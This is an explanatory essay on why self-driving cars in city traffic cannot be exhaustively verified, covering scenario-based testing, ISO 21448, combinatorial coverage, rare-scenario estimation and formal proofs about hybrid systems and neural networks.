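# Why urban driving cannot be exhaustively verified, and what evidence stands in for it

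## What it would mean to verify a car that drives itself in a city

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits. Several companies use these systems to run taxis in city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Before such a car goes on the street, its makers and the authorities want to know that it will drive safely, but they cannot establish this the way they usually would for a car part.

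*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contrasts self-driving cars with curtain airbags, which drop down over a car's side windows in a crash. Engineers measure how quickly the bag inflates and how much it holds across a range of temperatures and types of impact, and they run crash tests in a laboratory. They can do this because they can specify the conditions in which an airbag has to work and recreate them indoors. Conditions on public roads are too diverse and unpredictable for that. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard for systems that must interpret their surroundings to be safe, similarly excludes airbags because engineers already have well-trusted ways of checking them.

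Suppose a car with an automated driving system has to turn right at an ordinary city junction with traffic lights, a pedestrian crossing on each arm and a few parked vans. A cyclist is crossing the street the car is about to enter. To verify the car completely, even for this one junction, an engineer would have to show that it makes the turn safely every time, whoever else is there and whatever they do.

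### Verification, validation and testing

Testing means running a system in chosen cases and observing what it does. If a team sent the car round a corner two hundred times with a dummy cyclist on a rail, the team would learn how the car behaved in those two hundred runs.

Verification means checking that a system does what its specification requires. Car engineers use the word fairly loosely. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes it as a planned set of tests against written requirements. Computer scientists usually mean something stricter. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) defines verification as a way to get conclusive evidence that a system has a given property, and distinguishes it from testing because verification "seeks exhaustivity".

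Exhaustive verification means showing that a system meets its specification in every situation it could encounter. An engineer can try every case, which works for a lock with a four-digit code because there are only 10,000 codes, or prove a mathematical statement that covers all the cases at once. A proof needs a formally stated property and an accurate model of the real system. For a car at a junction, "the car yields to the cyclist" would have to become a statement about distances, speeds and times, and the model would have to include the cyclist as well as the car.

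Validation concerns whether the system is safe enough in actual use, including in situations that the specification's writers forgot. A car could meet its specification and still be dangerous if nobody had written anything about cyclists who ride against the traffic. Exhaustive validation would require a complete account of what can happen on the street, and no such account exists. Regulators and standards bodies do not demand exhaustive validation. ISO defines validation as assurance, from examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria "with a sufficient level of confidence". A criterion might be a maximum accident rate taken from traffic statistics. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for automated driving systems were adopted in June 2026. These rules take a similar approach. In the draft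 analysed in the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to show that its system has been sufficiently validated for its intended scope. It does so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### What the system does, and where

In these standards, driving includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5 according to who does which part. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver watches the road and catches the car's errors. At Level 3, the system watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so if something goes wrong, the system itself must bring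 the car to a reasonably safe state. Level 5 is the same, but without limits on where or when the system can drive.

Those limits are the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. For the car at the junction they might be a dozen districts, speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour and no snow. A narrow domain leaves engineers less to check, since they can ignore the junction under snow, but they still cannot control who crosses the road. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the limits also create a new duty to enforce them, which falls to the system because there is no human driver to notice when conditions have become too bad to go on. A cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast can put the car outside its domain in the middle of a turn.

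### From a sentence to a test

A scenario describes a course of events on the road, including what other road users do over time. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail for scenarios, and much of the later literature uses them. A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only this kind can be run in a simulator or on a test track.

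*SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for writing test scenarios, applies the three levels to a turn like the one above:

| Level | The right turn |
|---|---|
| Functional | At an intersection, a car turns right and a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5 to 3.5 m; car speed 1.0 to 2.0 m/s; bicycle speed 0.8 to 1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m; car speed 1.3 m/s; bicycle speed 1.0 m/s |

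If a tester moves through these ranges in steps of a tenth, there are 11 widths, 11 car speeds and 5 bicycle speeds, or 605 concrete scenarios. In steps of a hundredth, there are more than 418,000. The ranges are continuous, so a tester can always choose a smaller step, and the number of concrete scenarios has no upper limit. A coarse grid keeps the number manageable but can miss the worst cases. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained.

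The choice of ranges matters at least as much as the step. A bicycle doing 1.2 metres a second is moving at walking pace, and a cyclist at an ordinary 5 metres a second falls outside the example. The figures only illustrate a method, but a development team could make the same mistake in real testing. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised, so a team could reach full coverage of these ranges while learning very little about the people who actually cycle through the junction.

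Even a scenario with fixed values may leave open what road users do. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) finds two meanings of "concrete" in use. In one, the scenario fixes the road users' trajectories, and in the other it fixes only listed attributes. If the only attribute listed for the bicycle is a speed of 1.0 metre a second, the rider might still brake, swerve or carry on. Menzel and colleagues note that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when somebody adds the car's expected behaviour.

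### The scenarios nobody has thought of

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics, such as a dead sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The specification may omit something, such as an uncommon road sign (ISO's example), or the technology may have a limit, such as the range of a sensor. These weaknesses cause harm only in particular circumstances. For example, the car at the junction cannot see through a parked van, which matters only when a cyclist comes out from behind it.

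Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and by whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. The table below uses the names from *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021), a paper on testing for urban driving. The 2022 edition of the standard uses "hazardous" and "not hazardous" instead of "unsafe" and "safe".

| Group | At the junction | What engineers can do |
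|---|---|---|
| Known safe | A cyclist crosses in daylight, in plain view, and the car waits | Confirm it with tests |
| Known unsafe | Low sun behind the cyclist dazzles the cameras, and the team has seen it happen | Assess the risk, then change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown unsafe | Something that would cause a crash and that nobody on the team has imagined | Search for it, and estimate the risk that remains |
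| Unknown safe | Something equally unforeseen that the car would handle well | Nothing, until it turns up |

When a tester discovers a dangerous scenario, it moves from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and a successful repair makes it known safe. The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the number of scenarios in a group is a poor measure of risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A thousand undiscovered scenarios that each occur once a century may pose less risk than one that occurs every wet evening.

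The unknown unsafe group is the hardest because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has described. There is also no good way to tell how large the group is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the literature around the standard, finds 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Weber and colleagues knew of no commonly accepted way to uncover such scenarios systematically, especially in cities, because most of the research had dealt with motorways.

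One method in the standard is to vary the parameters of a scenario, systematically or at random, and see what goes wrong. This finds bad combinations of factors that somebody has already thought to include, but it could miss a problem like one Koopman and Widen describe. If a system's training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not detect a person at all. A tester could vary lane widths and bicycle speeds at the junction without finding this, because clothing colour is not among the parameters.

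Koopman and Widen also object that the standard presumes developers can identify and deal with enough scenarios before release to remove unreasonable risk. That may be impossible if danger on the road has a long tail, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. The standard does require developers to monitor their cars in use and to revisit the assessment when new hazards appear. Both sides expect surprises after release, but they disagree about whether a developer can show in advance that those surprises will be tolerable. Koopman and Widen seem to have the stronger argument, because the standard offers no measure of what is still undiscovered.

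### Three separate obstacles

The number of possible situations is the most obvious obstacle to verifying a self-driving car, but an infinite number would not by itself make verification impossible. Temperature also varies continuously, yet airbag engineers manage with a limited set of tests because they know which variables matter, and because a bag that inflates properly at 10 degrees and at 20 will almost certainly do so at 15. Neither condition holds for a car at a city junction. The street is an open-ended environment, meaning that its possible situations cannot be fully listed in advance, and software that recognises a cyclist in two camera images may fail on a third that looks much the same to a person.

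Even if a computer could simulate every situation, somebody would still have to decide what the car should do in each one, and there is no complete specification of correct driving. Sifakis reproduces a list of 28 competencies for self-driving cars from the California PATH research project, including turning at intersections and yielding to cyclists. Any driver understands these phrases, but breaking them down into properties that a machine can check seems to Sifakis an insurmountable problem. For yielding to cyclists, a specification would have to cover how far away the cyclist must be before the car may go, and what the car should do if the cyclist stops and waves it on. Menzel and colleagues cite earlier work on how to arrive at complete requirements, but add in a footnote that they think doing so is impossible for higher levels of automation.

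A simple rule can leave out a lot. In a crash that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and hit a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. Traffic law required the robotaxi to yield, and yielding to emergency vehicles is also on the California list. A specification based on lights and right of way would need to state exactly when a siren overrides a green signal and how soon the car must locate the siren. Machine learning leaves even more unspecified. The system learns from examples how to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, so there is no written requirement to verify it against.

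If complete checking is out of reach, one could let the car drive and count the harm it does, but deaths are rare. Suppose that human drivers kill someone at the junction once in fifty years on average. If cars ten times as dangerous replaced them all, there would still be about a four-in-five chance of no deaths there in the next year. Pooling many junctions helps, but Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving or more. This is a particular problem for ISO 21448 because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, the standard relies on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low, and the worst of those scenarios may not occur even once during the tests. Test cars have also usually carried a trained operator who takes over when a failure looks imminent, so developers have had to work out afterwards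 whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

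## Counting the situations that a city street can produce

The 605 versions of the right turn in the previous section came from three numbers that stayed fixed throughout the turn. A real junction has many more features, and the people in it keep changing what they do.

Some features of a scene stay the same while the car turns, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the position of the parked vans. Twelve such features with five possible values each have 5^12 combinations, or about 244 million. Nobody could try them all with a car on a track, but a computer cluster running a thousand simulations a second would finish in under three days.

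With those twelve features fixed, the other road users can still move. At each of ten moments during the turn, two cyclists, two pedestrians and a van driver each choose to speed up, slow down, carry on or change direction. That makes 50 choices with four options each, or 4^50 possible sequences, about 1.3 × 10^30. Running them all at a billion simulations a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

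Time and interaction add far more situations than weather or road type do. A thirteenth static feature would multiply the first count by five. An eleventh moment would multiply the second by 1,024, because all five road users choose again, and a sixth road user would multiply it by more than a million. Narrowing the operational design domain therefore has a limited effect. A ban on driving in snow removes one of the five weather values, but the same sequences of movement remain possible in the other four.

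The count is crude. A pedestrian who has reached the far kerb no longer matters, and a van cannot change direction every second. But even if only one sequence in a million were physically possible, the remaining sequences would still take 40 million years. The count also leaves out possibilities, because real people have more than four options and can choose at any moment. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". They also know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely, so even the list of twelve features depends on someone's judgment.

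Each new version of the software changes which situations need testing, because what happens in a scenario depends partly on the car. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give a motorway example. One version of a system moves into a gap between two cars and comes too close to one of them, so the test exposes a fault. Another version keeps larger distances and never starts the lane change, so its developers learn very little from the same test and need new tests made for that version.

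### Testing combinations of factors

Testers of ordinary software also face more cases than they can run. They usually rely on the fact that a few conditions may be enough to trigger a fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, imagine a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Any test with those two settings will find the fault, whatever the other settings are. A tester who suspects such faults can look for a small set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once.

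Testers call such a set a covering array. It can cover pairs, triples or larger groups of features, and t is the size of the group. Any two of the twelve static features above have 25 combinations of values. Each test contains only one of those 25, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests. By the same reasoning, covering every combination of t features takes at least 5^t tests, which is 15,625 for groups of six. A covering array needs fewer tests than testing every combination of all twelve features because each test covers 66 pairs and 924 groups of six at once.

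Real arrays are larger than these minimums because some combinations inevitably repeat. Covering every pair of values for 20 factors with ten values each takes at least 100 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that needed 180. Even at several times the minimum size, a six-way array for the twelve features would contain a tiny fraction of the 244 million cases.

Whether six is enough depends on how many conditions real faults require. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied this since 1999. Kuhn and colleagues drew on earlier work on 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, 97% involved flaws that testing all pairs could have detected, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures,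 and none needed more than six. The team also found no failure that needed more than six in 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, reports that after further studies, including some of databases and network security software, nobody had yet seen a failure involving more than six variables.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though it does not guarantee that they will find every defect. That caution is sensible because these studies counted only faults that somebody had noticed, reported and explained, and 233 of the 342 recalls lacked the necessary detail. If a fault needed nine conditions at once, and each held a fifth of the time independently of the others, the fault would appear about once in two million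 cases and could easily be missing from the records.

### Learned systems and unlisted factors

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page last updated in June 2026, extends the six-factor finding to self-driving cars and suggests testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. Its example of a rare combination is a fatal crash involving four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. But NIST calls the testing of autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem. It gives no count of the factors behind failures in learned driving systems comparable to the one for medical devices. The method in *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning, assumes that a few factors cause most failures.

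There is good reason to doubt that the finding carries over directly, because the number of factors in a failure depends on how it is described. An investigator can sum up the truck crash in four phrases, but a camera system receives the scene as a very large number of pixel values, and "white truck against a bright sky" is a pattern spread across many of them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) reproduces images in which a deliberate alteration, too faint to see without magnification, stops a neural network from recognising a car or a bus. A list of weather conditions, vehicle colours and road types would not include that alteration.

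Combinatorial tests find real faults in driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that tested Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator and found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. NIST also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which three-way tests found every type of fault on the experimenters' list, while random and search-based tests did not do so in every experiment. The comparison helps in choosing a search method, but a list of known fault types cannot show how many factors must combine to trigger the next fault.

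Researchers also disagree about whether covering more combinations correlates with fewer errors in a neural network. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that it does, contradicting an earlier claim by Li and colleagues. The experiment used images of handwritten digits, which vary far less than street scenes.

Driving also falls outside the conditions that Kuhn and colleagues set for their method, which they warned may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. If each of the 50 choices at the junction counts as a factor, a crash that requires ten particular choices occurs in about one random sequence in a million. A set of 50,000 tests that covered smaller groups of choices and was otherwise random would have about a 5% chance of including those ten. NIST has since produced a tool that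 applies the combinatorial approach to sequences of events, but a tester still has to name the events.

Covering arrays can't test factors nobody has listed, such as the yellow clothing in Koopman and Widen's example. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding random tests, because a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers. Random tests help with that problem, but they also draw their values from a list, so they miss unlisted factors too.

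Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a more awkward example, in which every element is ordinary. A pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. At a roadworks, a worker holds a pole with the same sign on it, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground, which a tester might not think to vary even when carefully combining signs, poles and pedestrians.

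### Grouping cases that are alike

A fair objection to a figure like 10^30 is that most of these sequences differ in ways that do not matter. If a pedestrian walks away from the junction, it makes no difference whether she speeds up at the third moment or the fourth. Testers group such cases into an equivalence class, in which correct behaviour in one case implies correct behaviour in all the others. They then test one or two cases from each class.

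Grouping can greatly reduce the number of sequences to test. If the four actions at the junction were reduced to two, "gets in the car's way" and "does not", there would be 2^50 sequences, which would take 13 days to test at a billion simulations a second. With five moments instead of ten, there would be only about 34 million, fewer than the static cases. Exhaustive testing could therefore be manageable despite the size of the original count, if an engineer could justify these groupings.

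To justify these groups, the engineer has to know which features of a situation affect the system's behaviour, and that the behaviour does not change in an important way within any group. In conventional software, the engineer can often read this from the code. If a program brakes whenever a gap is below 20 metres, and nothing else in it depends on the gap, then gaps of 25 and 40 metres belong in the same group and gaps of 19 and 21 do not. The tester can then concentrate on values near 20, since failures tend to cluster at such boundaries.

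No line of code in a neural network marks the boundary between situations it handles differently. As Kuhn points out, the code stays the same while the network's behaviour depends on connections and weights that come from training. Engineers can still group situations that look alike to them, but the network may divide them differently. Koopman shows detectors that missed a person standing next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. A tester who had put all pedestrians at the same distance into one class would have expected the same result with or without the pole. Retraining can also move the boundaries, so a grouping that held for one version of the software may fail for the next.

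In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort traffic scenes into categories. The scenes were three-second clips from drone recordings of German motorways, with up to nine vehicles in each. The researchers then checked whether scenes in the same category led to the same next move (staying in lane, changing left or changing right). When the network sorted scenes it had not seen in training, categories still contained scenes with different next moves, though they were less mixed with 253 categories than with 64. The researchers had no reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories.

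The network sorted scenes by the positions and speeds of vehicles, so even a perfectly uniform category could include one scene with low sun and another with rain. To use the categories as equivalence classes, a developer would also need evidence that the driving system behaves equally well throughout each one.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A team that cannot list every type of situation may still be able to estimate how much of the traffic its list leaves out. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 passages through junctions and its engineers have sorted them into types, 120 of which appear exactly once. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next passage will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of passages. Here that gives 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%.

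This works because the next passage is in almost the same position as each passage already in the log. Of the 10,000 logged passages, 120 are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, so 1.2% would have been new to somebody who had seen all the rest. The chance that the next passage will be new is therefore also about 1.2%. At that rate, about 60 of a fleet's 5,000 daily passages should be of types not yet in the log, at least on the first day.

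The rule estimates a share of traffic, but not the number of missing types or how dangerous they are. It also assumes that the log is a fair sample of future driving, so a team that deliberately looks for dangerous cases, as in importance sampling, has to correct for that. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers classify situations. If they label every cyclist "cyclist at junction", a rider coming the wrong way down the street counts as familiar, and the estimate falls even though the traffic has not changed.

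Hauer and colleagues ask when a team can stop collecting data. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, with scenario types in place of the football stickers that children collect. If a type makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, the chance of missing it in S independent observations is (1 − p)^S. To bring that chance down to 5%, S has to be about 3/p, and for 1%, about 4.6/p. A type ten times as rare therefore needs ten times as much data.

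The full method takes the known types with their frequencies, adds an imaginary type of a chosen rarity, and simulates random draws until every type has turned up. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many observations a team needs for a given chance of seeing every type. In one example, a team has 50,000 observations of 45 types. If the imaginary type occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the team needs 46,561 observations for a 99% chance of seeing every type, so it can stop. If the imaginary type occurs once in 100,000, the team needs 512,982, so it has to keep collecting.

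Hauer and colleagues describe the first result as a 99% probability that no such type exists. Strictly, it means that the team would have had about a 99% chance of seeing such a type if one existed. The table gives the number of observations needed for a 95% chance. The 45 motorway types and 30 city types are invented, while the 128 categories come from the motorway recordings used by Roßberg and colleagues.

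| How often the missing type occurs | 45 motorway types | 30 city types | 128 recorded motorway categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 scenarios | 3,001 | 46,007 | 29,986 |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,312 | 47,876 | 35,549 |
| Once in 100,000 | 333,595 | 299,600 | 301,999 |

The city column starts high because fifteen of its known types are very rare, and the team has to wait for those too. Roßberg and colleagues found that the number of known types matters because finer sorting produces rarer categories, whereas Hauer and colleagues had concluded that it hardly matters. With 64 categories, Roßberg's team needed 3,853 observations for a missing type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios. Their training set had 9,841 scenes, which would count as complete with 64 categories but badly incomplete with 128. They ran fewer simulations than the method calls for, so their figures are approximate.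 They had also balanced the data between lane changes and lane keeping, so the frequencies are not those of ordinary traffic.

Both estimates require independent observations, so ten cars in the same traffic jam don't count as ten observations. The estimates also apply only to the places where the data came from. Hauer and colleagues note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The same would apply to a fleet that collected its data in one city and then moved to another. Even with a complete list of the types of situation, the team would still need to know whether it had tested each type thoroughly enough, which Hauer and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

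### The heavy tail

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that rare situations may together account for most of the remaining danger. If so, a developer could fix every problem it found and hardly make the car safer.

His example compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer drives a billion test miles. In the first world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The developer sees only about 1% of them. Even if it fixes all the kinds it saw, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, compared with every million before.

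The developer would record about 1,000 surprises in either world, but it could use the Good-Turing rule to work out which world it was in. In the first world, almost every surprise in the log is a repeat, so the estimate of what remains unseen is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so about 99% of the danger comes from kinds that have not yet appeared. A developer with a good log could make this comparison for its own fleet.

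Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A car that slows down for any object it cannot identify might handle thousands of kinds at once, including many that its developers have never seen. If repairs generalise this way, the outlook in the second world is better than the arithmetic suggests.

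But repairs can also do less than the example assumes. Koopman writes that retraining may fail to fix even the problem it targets, and he suspects that fixes are harder in systems where one network handles everything from camera to steering. The world also keeps producing new kinds of surprise. He argues that developers need to catch enough of them for the remaining risk to be tolerable, rather than all of them. He thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. His two worlds show why a long list of repaired faults is weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how often the faults repeat, though they do not establish his forecast.

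### What a coverage percentage is a percentage of

Developers often summarise their testing in a coverage figure, but the same tests can produce very different figures, all correct, depending on whether one counts single values or combinations of them. In an example from Kuhn with four yes-or-no factors, four tests cover all eight single values (100%), 19 of the 24 possible pairs (79%), 15 of the 32 triples (47%) and 4 of the 16 complete cases (25%).

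Recent coverage measures differ mainly in their denominators. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts simulated scenarios along six dimensions, including the driving conditions, the interaction between road users and the kind of failure. Each dimension has a list of permitted categories. The score is a weighted average of the shares of categories and pairs of categories that the tests have reached. Changing the weights would change the score for the same tests.

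Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent traffic as a network of road users linked by relations such as "following" or "opposite". One of their measures is the percentage of road users who fit predefined patterns. It can capture how several vehicles are arranged, which a list of separate factors handles badly. They report that in most situations, coverage arguments are based on single factors or combinations of two or three, well short of the six in NIST's finding.

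*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict, such as turning across another vehicle's path, taken from a large study of human drivers. A list based on real driving is less arbitrary than an invented one, but it records the conflicts that human drivers get into, and a car driven by software may get into different ones.

Coverage can reach 100% if the set of situations is small enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports complete coverage after 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction. The simulations covered the hazards and unsafe control actions identified in the paper's own analysis, along with a space of three parameters: the car's speed, the time left before a collision and the grip of the road. The tests reached every part of this set, but the steering manoeuvres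 avoided a collision only 81% of the time.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, or whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operational design domain. A database can score well on coverage and still lack some of those details.

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) scored 1,000 camera frames for conditions that make pedestrians hard to see, such as partial occlusion, distance and glare. A small pedestrian-detection model missed at least one person in one of those conditions in 98.5% of the 200 highest-scoring frames, compared with 34.0% of 200 frames chosen at random. The method was good at finding the model's failures, but only under conditions named in advance and present in the data, so the 98.5% does not measure coverage of the road. About two of the 1,000 frames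 showed night or low light, so no selection from them could reveal much about driving after dark. In the protocol, Hüger asks testers to report gaps like this alongside the score.

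## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a test programme checks only a finite number. For example, we can prove that a car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate b stops within a distance of v²/2b, without testing every speed. But the proof describes an idealised car that always achieves the braking rate b. On ice, where the tyres cannot deliver that rate, the formula is still correct for the idealised car, but the actual car slides further than v²/2b.

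A proof needs a precise definition of "safe" as well as a model. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to write traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. One example is G(por → (sd U pos)), which means that at all times (G), if a pedestrian is on the road (por), the car slows down (sd) until (U) the pedestrian is on the pavement (pos).

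A computer can check this rule against any sequence of events, but few people would want a car to follow it literally. The car would have to slow down for a pedestrian a hundred metres behind it, and if she never left the road, it would break the rule whatever it did. Engineers can fix such faults by adding distances and directions, and researchers have formalised parts of German traffic law, including rules on overtaking. Even so, Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated cars should follow such specifications. The formula also takes as given whether a pedestrian is on the road, which the car's cameras and software have to work out.

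### Checking every state

Model checking is the most direct way to prove such a property. A program starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible next step and records each state it reaches. When it finds no new states, it has covered every possible sequence of events in the model, including endless ones. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there so engineers can replay them.

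This avoids some of the growth in the previous section's count, which reached about 10^30 sequences of movements at a junction. Many of those sequences lead to the same state, with each road user in the same place and at the same speed, and the program only has to continue from that state once. Modelling a longer period therefore adds few states, but adding road users still adds a great many. Suppose the model divides a junction 40 metres across into one-metre squares and allows ten speeds and eight directions. Each road user then has 128,000 possible states, and the car, two cyclists, two pedestrians and a van have about 4 × 10^30 possible combinations of states. One more cyclist multiplies that number by 128,000. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

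Model checkers can often avoid listing every state individually. They can describe a large set of states with a single formula, or leave out details that cannot affect the property being checked. These techniques work well on computer chips, whose parts repeat in regular patterns. On a street, someone would have to show that the omitted details don't matter. Testers face the same difficulty when they group scenarios into classes. One-metre squares are too coarse for this junction, because a car that passes half a metre from a cyclist and a car that hits him could occupy the same squares.

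### Continuous motion

Real vehicles move continuously, so a hybrid system models them more accurately than a grid of squares does. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a change from cruising to braking when a gap falls below 20 metres. The safety question is whether the system can ever reach a bad state, such as one in which the car and the cyclist occupy the same space.

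Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved in 1995 that no algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. Even a fairly simple hybrid system can imitate a computer by storing numbers in the values of its continuous variables. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Henzinger and his colleagues also identified a class of systems for which an algorithm can answer the question. In that class, a variable must take a new starting value whenever its rate of change switches to a different range. A car's position does not reset when the car starts to brake, so ordinary driving falls outside the class.

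The result does not settle whether a particular car is safe, and people can still prove things about particular systems. A common method is to calculate a region guaranteed to contain every place the car could be, and another for a nearby cyclist. If the two regions never touch, the car and cyclist cannot collide in the model. If they do touch, a collision may still be impossible, because the regions can include places the car or cyclist could not actually be.

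### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is a formula whose numbers are all known, so a verifier has an exact description of it, but the formula's length makes it hard to check. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the verifier knew which units were passing on their inputs and which were outputting zero, the rest of the calculation would be linear. But with n units, there are up to 2^n combinations to consider.

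In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that are either on or off, is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample once they have it, but no known algorithm efficiently finds one, or rules one out, in every case. They then applied their tool to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and therefore up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of on and off units. The tool split a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, so it didn't have to check most of the combinations. With it, the team proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

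Researchers have since tried to verify much larger networks. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the latest annual competition for verification tools has 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its inclusion does not mean that any tool proved every property set for it.

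The problems closest to driving use smaller or simplified networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. It also describes a version of the object detector YOLO that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. Two transformer image classifiers had so few layers that they labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

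In the main part of the 2025 competition, the winning tool produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but failed on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the chip that runs the network has to round. So even when every parameter of a network is known, a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one the computer performs.

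### No formula for a pedestrian

The inputs to the aircraft networks were quantities such as speed and course, so "the other aircraft is far away" was easy to write as an inequality. The input to a camera network is a grid of brightness values. Nobody has a formula that identifies exactly which grids show a pedestrian, and anyone who had one could use it in place of the network. Nobody can therefore yet write "the network detects every pedestrian" as a statement that a verifier can check.

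Researchers usually prove a narrower property called robustness. They start with an image that a person has labelled, and prove that the network gives the same answer if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. For the YOLO detector, at least one of its boxes must still identify the same object. Such a proof addresses the faint alterations that made networks overlook a car or a bus in Koopman's examples.

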